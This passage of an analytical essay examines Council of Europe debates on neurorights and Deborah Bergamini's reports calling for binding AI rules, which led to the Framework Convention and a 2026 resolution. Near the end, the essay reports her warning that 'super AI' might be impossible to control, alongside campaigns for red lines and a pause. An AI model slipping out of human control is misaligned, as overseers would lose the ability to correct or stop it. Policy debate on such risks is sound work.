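The main objection is that the European Convention on Human Rights already protects the mind. Speakers argued this at a Council of Europe workshop in November 2025, summarised in the *Report of the Rapporteurs Workshop on Human Rights and Neurotechnologies* (2026). In their view, the right to a fair trial already excludes evidence extracted from a suspect's mental activity, and the right to private life covers mental privacy, integrity and psychological continuity. The ban on inhuman treatment applies to the worst interference, such as coercive brain stimulation, and allows no exceptions. The Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and has repeatedly applied it to technologies its drafters could not have imagined.

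In his analysis, published the month before the workshop, Andorno had argued that this flexibility has limits. In 1986, the Court refused to read a right to divorce into the Convention because the drafters had not included one. He also argued that the Court's cases on mental integrity concern harm that other mistreatment caused indirectly, as when German police forced a suspect to take a drug that made him vomit. An attack through an implant would act on the brain directly. That difference gives his argument little support, because a court that protects people from indirect mental harm has even more reason to protect them from direct harm.

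His argument about timing is more convincing. Courts wait for a complaint, may take years and decide one case at a time, whereas legislation can set out in advance what companies and users may do. The workshop speakers agreed that courts are reactive and that states must legislate. They also admitted that it is often unclear which right applies, or whether freedom of thought covers every thought. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the detail belongs in new human rights or in rules that apply existing ones.

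The speakers also warned that proclaiming more rights could devalue existing ones and fragment the law. One answer is to define the new rights narrowly. Andorno, for example, limits mental integrity to cases of harm so that it does not duplicate mental privacy. He also thinks that a named right to mental privacy would show that the inner self is at stake, not just another category of data.

Mardinly had told Becht that, in practice, ordinary advertising might breach a right to cognitive liberty because it exploits subconscious preferences, and that treatment for addiction might interfere with a person's freedom to consume. Becht recorded the objection without answering it. His definition is open to it because he wanted the brain to be free from technological "(or other)" interference. Limiting the right to devices that act on the brain would exclude advertising, and requiring consent would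 allow voluntary treatment.

Others doubt that brain data are special. De Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, asked whether they can be traced to an individual as DNA can. They may be sensitive even if they cannot, because they can reveal early signs of Alzheimer's disease. But Andorno notes that eye tracking and voice recognition can also reveal neurological conditions or mental states, so a law limited to brain recordings would miss part of the problem.

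### The request for a protocol and what came of it

Becht's committee adopted his draft texts unanimously on 9 September 2020. PACE's press release, *Setting ethical and legal frameworks*, described the committee as advocating the creation of neurorights, but the resolution asks states only to "consider" them. In the accompanying recommendation, PACE asked the Committee of Ministers to support the work of the Council of Europe's bioethics committee and ensure that it considered protecting neurorights through an additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. This request was only to study a protocol, but it was still more specific than what Cilevičs and Lacroix obtained. It was also ambitious, since people could take violations of such a protocol to the Strasbourg court.

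The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers replied on 23 February 2022 in *The brain-computer interface*. The ministers "fully" agreed that the issues were important but did not commit to a protocol. They pointed to a report by Ienca that the bioethics committee had published in October 2021 and to a round table it had held with the OECD that November. The round table concluded that specific neurorights might matter one day but that developing them could be premature.

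A new biomedicine committee took over the work in 2022 and commissioned Andorno's 2025 analysis, so both people who made the original proposal have now advised the Council of Europe on it. Andorno had become less attached to the idea of new rights. He thought the question of whether they were really "new" was mostly theoretical, and advised ministers to begin with a non-binding recommendation. A binding protocol could follow, but he suggested adding it to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's biomedicine treaty, which does not let individuals bring complaints to the Court.

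The workshop speakers likewise preferred guidelines and recommendations for particular fields, such as employment and criminal justice. A draft from the Council of Europe would apply its data protection convention to neural data. Leblanc reports in *Council of Europe adopts new ‘Strategic Plan for Human Rights in Biomedicine’* that the organisation's biomedicine plan for 2026–2030 also covers neurotechnology. The protocol Becht wanted ministers to consider does not exist six years after his report.

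Chile went further. When Becht wrote, its legislators were considering a constitutional right to mental identity and a law that would treat brain data like donated organs. The less sweeping amendment they passed in 2021 requires science and technology to respect physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. The judges relied on both the right to privacy and the amended provision, so the case shows that courts can enforce such protection, but not that the right to privacy alone would have been insufficient.

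In November 2025 UNESCO approved a recommendation on neurotechnology, which does not bind states. Ara's *It is necessary to put limits on neurotechnology* (2026) called it the first global ethics framework for the field. Andorno sat on the expert group that developed the draft.

Becht led the centre-right Agir ensemble group in the French National Assembly from May 2020 until June 2022, and that July he became minister delegate for foreign trade. He gave up his National Assembly seat in August, so he could no longer sit in the Parliamentary Assembly. He left the government in January 2024 and returned to the National Assembly the following month. He also went back to teaching at the University of Haute Alsace, according to his declaration of interests to HATVP, the French transparency authority.

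## Bergamini's case for a binding treaty, from 2019 to 2026

Deborah Bergamini's report led the Assembly to ask ministers to support a binding treaty on AI in general, a more direct request than the reports by Cilevičs, Lacroix or Becht produced. Bergamini, a former marketing director at the Italian public broadcaster RAI, belongs to Forza Italia, the party Silvio Berlusconi founded. Her committee proposed the subject in April 2019 and appointed her rapporteur that June.

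### What she said before the report

Bergamini called for national and international rules at a committee hearing on 2 October 2019, early in her work, according to PACE's *AI will be a determining factor for the future of humanity* (2019). Birgit Schippers, who taught politics in Belfast, warned the committee that AI could treat people from vulnerable communities unjustly. Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official whom Cilevičs also relied on, said it was time to move from discussion to regulation. Yannick Meneceur of the Council of Europe described a new, participatory "internet democracy".

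About a week later, in a speech at the OECD in Paris, Bergamini (2019) said that the only limits on technology companies were often codes they had written themselves. She asked whether private algorithms should carry out public functions. She also said that people were already handing over everyday decisions to AI, often without noticing.

Her most concrete proposal came in April 2020, when governments were using AI to track the pandemic. Agence Europe's *COVID-19, PACE rapporteur calls for reduction of artificial intelligence surveillance* (2020) reports that she accepted AI could help detect outbreaks but wanted governments to limit the purpose and duration of such monitoring and scale it back afterwards. Anyone could later check whether a government had done so. The resolution based on her report has no such time limit, only a general request to restrict the use of AI to control people.

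Her committee also heard Dario Fumagalli, a privacy lawyer, in January 2020. In May and June she spoke by video to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and to three Facebook policy staff, Marisa Jiménez Martín, Janne Elvelid and Michela Palladino. She listed the topics of these conversations, including the need for regulation, but did not report what the Facebook staff argued.

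### Why she thought AI threatened democracy

In the memorandum PACE published in September 2020, Bergamini argued that AI had made political manipulation much easier. Social media platforms record what people read and like, and their algorithms use this to choose what people see next. Because the platforms earn money from people's attention, the algorithms promote whatever keeps people on the site, even if it is false. Political advertisers can describe the kind of voter they want to reach, and the platform's software picks the individuals.

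Her best evidence came from Facebook's own researchers, who had found that its recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. The company was therefore helping these groups grow, although the figure doesn't show how many people would have found them anyway.

Cambridge Analytica was a weaker example. Bergamini called the case "clear" in Paris, but in the memorandum she wrote more carefully that critics had accused the consultancy of helping Donald Trump win the 2016 election. In October 2020, shortly before the Assembly voted, Britain's data protection regulator reported that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of its staff had doubted the accuracy of those methods.

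She also blamed algorithms for "echo chambers", in which people see only views like their own. Later research has made this less certain. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. After three months, what the users saw had changed greatly, but their political polarisation had not measurably fallen. The experiment could not test how a whole society would change without such algorithms.

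Her second worry was the power of a few companies, which, she wrote, now set the political agenda as well as providing channels of communication. She accused platforms of spreading misinformation and of censoring views their owners disliked. These complaints are compatible, but they call for conflicting rules, since a platform that has to remove more falsehoods will also remove more legitimate opinions by mistake. In January 2021, after Twitter closed Trump's account, she told the Assembly that she was not defending his use of social media. Her concern, according to PACE's *Ms Deborah Bergamini*, was that digital giants now exercised a public function without any democratic governance of the internet.

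She worried about governments too, because facial recognition can deter people from joining a demonstration by removing the anonymity of the crowd. She also cited a 2019 survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. She objected that AI systems find statistical patterns without understanding causes, and that political choices depend on interests and values, so people with a democratic mandate must make them and answer for them.

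### From company promises to a convention

Bergamini thought ethics codes were useful for raising awareness but could not hold anyone to account. She cited Google, which published AI principles in 2018, then set up an outside ethics board in 2019 and closed it in less than two weeks. Later events support her. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, which it could do because the pledge was voluntary.

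The Assembly went further in its recommendation, where it also described non-binding rules, or "soft law", as insufficient so far. It had less evidence for this, because the OECD's AI principles were only 17 months old and the Committee of Ministers had issued its guidelines on algorithms six months earlier.

Bergamini wanted an international framework because the companies operate across borders and most states, in her view, would otherwise tolerate their misconduct. In Paris she had said that the Council of Europe could make a difference because its members already shared a legal space. Her argument is a good reason for governments to cooperate, but it does not show that only a treaty would work. The EU, for example, can regulate American companies that do business in Europe without the United States joining a treaty.

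The Assembly therefore asked ministers to support a "legally binding instrument governing artificial intelligence, possibly in the form of a convention". It wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to everyone involved and include ways to enforce it. That wording comes from the committee and the Assembly. In her memorandum, Bergamini called for a "legal framework" with independent oversight, but not specifically for a convention.

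### Objections and replies

Bergamini disagreed with people who thought it too early for new law. "We are already late," she had said in Paris. She gave a better reason in the memorandum, where she wrote that it is often impossible to undo the damage once a harmful technology is in use. This supports checking systems before their release. But the Assembly also said in the resolution that AI's long-term effects were "far from being clear", and it is hard to prohibit a harm that nobody can yet describe. A treaty of general principles avoids this problem by leaving the details for later, but it gives companies less guidance about what they may do.

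Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, accepted regulation but wanted separate rules for fields such as self-driving cars and health technology. Bergamini reported his view without directly answering it, and the resolution combines a general treaty with rules for particular sectors where necessary. Separate rules suit medical devices better than they suit her subject, because one recommendation algorithm can affect news, advertising and elections at once.

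She wrote that big companies can usually afford fines "no matter the amount". This is too sweeping, since EU data protection law already allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Her point about timing is stronger, because a fine imposed after an election does not cause it to be rerun. She wanted an expert body that would act in advance and involve all stakeholders, presumably including the companies, but she did not explain how it would remain independent of them.

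### From the recommendation to the treaty

CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* appeared on 17 December 2020, eight weeks after the vote. CAHAI found gaps in existing law and favoured combining binding and non-binding instruments. In their reply to the Assembly, which PACE published in July 2021, the ministers quoted their decision in Hamburg that May to give priority to a legal framework. They had told their deputies to focus on a possible binding instrument with general principles, along with further instruments for particular sectors, and wanted negotiations to begin by May 2022.

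This was close to what the Assembly had requested, but the ministers cited CAHAI's study and did not say the recommendation had influenced them. They had also set up CAHAI three weeks before Bergamini's first hearing. She can fairly be credited with helping build parliamentary support for a treaty, but there is no evidence that she caused the treaty or helped draft it. From March 2021 until October 2022 she was a junior minister for relations with parliament in Mario Draghi's government. The Assembly's list of news items about her has nothing on AI between October 2020 and May 2026.

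A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the treaty and finished its draft in March 2024. The Assembly then gave its opinion, with Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir of Iceland as rapporteur. All 66 members who voted supported the opinion, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

In that opinion, PACE's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Assembly welcomed the draft but called its treatment of companies "a significant loophole". States must apply the treaty's principles and obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state may either do the same or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. So a state can't ignore private AI, but it can decide how strictly to treat it. The Assembly asked its member states to apply the principles and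 obligations to all companies.

It also proposed allowing exemptions for national security only when necessary, and deleting the clause that excludes national defence. The ministers kept both exclusions when they adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The defence clause repeats a limit in the Council of Europe's statute, so deleting it might have changed little. The security exemption matters more to Bergamini's case, since security services carry out much of the surveillance she feared. The treaty requires these services to respect international law and democratic institutions, but does not oblige states to apply its detailed safeguards to them.

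| What the Assembly wanted in 2020 | What the Framework Convention provides |
|---|---|
| A binding instrument, possibly a convention | A binding treaty, open to states outside Europe |
| Duties for everyone involved | Full duties for public authorities; a choice of measures for most private companies |
| Coverage of the whole life cycle | Coverage of the life cycle, with an exemption for most research and development before release |
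| Limits on the use of AI to control people | General human rights duties, but a national security exemption |
| Protection against election interference and manipulation | A duty to seek to protect democratic processes and people's ability to form opinions freely |
| Safeguards against the concentration of power in a few companies | No specific rule |
| An expert body that acts in advance | National oversight bodies, risk assessments and a conference of the states that join |

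The Assembly's other suggestions included protection for whistle-blowers and a duty to create mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses of AI. The treaty has no article on whistle-blowers, and it requires states only to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed.

The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. In 2025 Digital Watch reported 14 signatures. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. That had not happened by 24 June 2026, when the Assembly urged governments to ratify. The European Parliament backed the EU's participation that year by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

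### The second report

Bergamini returned to the subject in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026), a report that her committee adopted unanimously on 20 May 2026. It lists three hearings from the previous year. In March the committee heard the political philosopher Daniel Innerarity of the European University Institute, who also contributed to her analysis of geopolitics. In June it questioned Courtney Bowman of the data company Palantir, Audrey Herblin-Stoop of the French developer Mistral AI, and Julie Lavet and Ben Nimmo of OpenAI. In December it heard Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had represented civil society groups in the committee that negotiated the treaty.

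Fanucci had told Reuters when the treaty opened for signature that its wording was so broad and had so many caveats that it might be hard to enforce. She also criticised its security exemption and its weaker scrutiny of companies. Bergamini called the treaty pioneering but "not enough", and wanted democratic oversight of all AI systems. She did not discuss the loophole the Assembly had identified in 2024, and the new resolution does not repeat the request that states apply the treaty fully to companies.

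She had better evidence of political persuasion than in 2020. She cited experiments in Canada and the United States in which talking with a chatbot changed how people intended to vote. In the Canadian experiment, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten percentage points. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, so the effect in a real campaign could be much smaller.

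Her remedies also changed. In 2020 she described the automated removal of posts as censorship, but the 2026 resolution suggests mandatory fact-checking on social media. That would give the fact-checkers considerable power over political debate, and she did not say who they should be.

Bergamini now gave more space to what AI could do for democracy, such as explaining complicated policies to citizens or finding common ground among thousands of respondents to a public consultation. Diella, Albania's "AI minister" for public procurement, was a less reassuring example. Bergamini noted that the government had launched it to make procurement transparent and incorruptible. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors accused senior officials of the agency that built Diella of rigging public tenders.

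The biggest addition to Bergamini's case was an argument about European innovation. Critics said that the EU had fallen behind because it regulated too much, and Bergamini called the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy". She argued that good rules give companies a safe and predictable environment, and that Europe's real problems may be fragmented capital markets, the lack of a single digital market, harsh bankruptcy laws and a dislike of risk. These causes are plausible, but they don't rule out that regulation also slows innovation. The resolution contains a partial concession on this point, a call for governments to streamline regulation in promising fields and remove barriers to innovation.

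### A global body and a pause on "super AI"

In 2020 Bergamini had wanted oversight built into the treaty, but now she suggested a separate world body for AI that could set common standards and coordinate the many existing initiatives. The Assembly asked all states to consider such a body. It could reach countries that never join the Framework Convention, but it would need the agreement of the United States and China, whose competition over AI she described at length.

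The Assembly also asked states to consider drawing "clear red lines" for some technologies and pausing work on "super AI", which would surpass human abilities. Bergamini's memorandum describes two campaigns from 2025, one for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and one for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. She warned that super AI might be impossible to control and suggested nuclear treaties as a possible model. But she did not argue for a moratorium in her conclusions, and the resolution does not specify which technologies should be off limits or when a pause would end.

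She was wrong to repeat the 2020 appendix's description of current AI as "narrow", because by 2026 a single model could explain a policy, write software and work on a mathematical proof. AFP's "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (October 2026) reported that people had used general-purpose models to solve dozens of historical codes. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) found that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

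Bergamini defined "general" AI as able to apply what it has learned to different contexts and match human abilities. Current models clearly do the first, but researchers still dispute how close they are to the second. Her mistake does not weaken her case for regulating the harms AI already causes, and the treaty's definition of AI covers both narrow and general systems. But the mistake makes the moratorium look less urgent than it is, because a government that thinks all AI is narrow may assume it has plenty of time to decide what counts as "super".

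The Assembly debated her report on 24 June 2026. She opened by asking her colleagues how they knew that what they were seeing was real, a question she said would have seemed ridiculous two years earlier. The Assembly adopted Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), by 91 votes to three, with two abstentions.

Members added three requests to the committee's draft. They asked for no gap between the rules for AI and those for online platforms, now that people use chatbots as search engines. They also asked the treaty's signatories to coordinate how they apply it, and European states to avoid depending on foreign or private suppliers of AI. They left the clause on red lines and the moratorium unchanged. Unlike in 2020, the Assembly adopted no accompanying recommendation, so it did not formally ask the Committee of Ministers to act.
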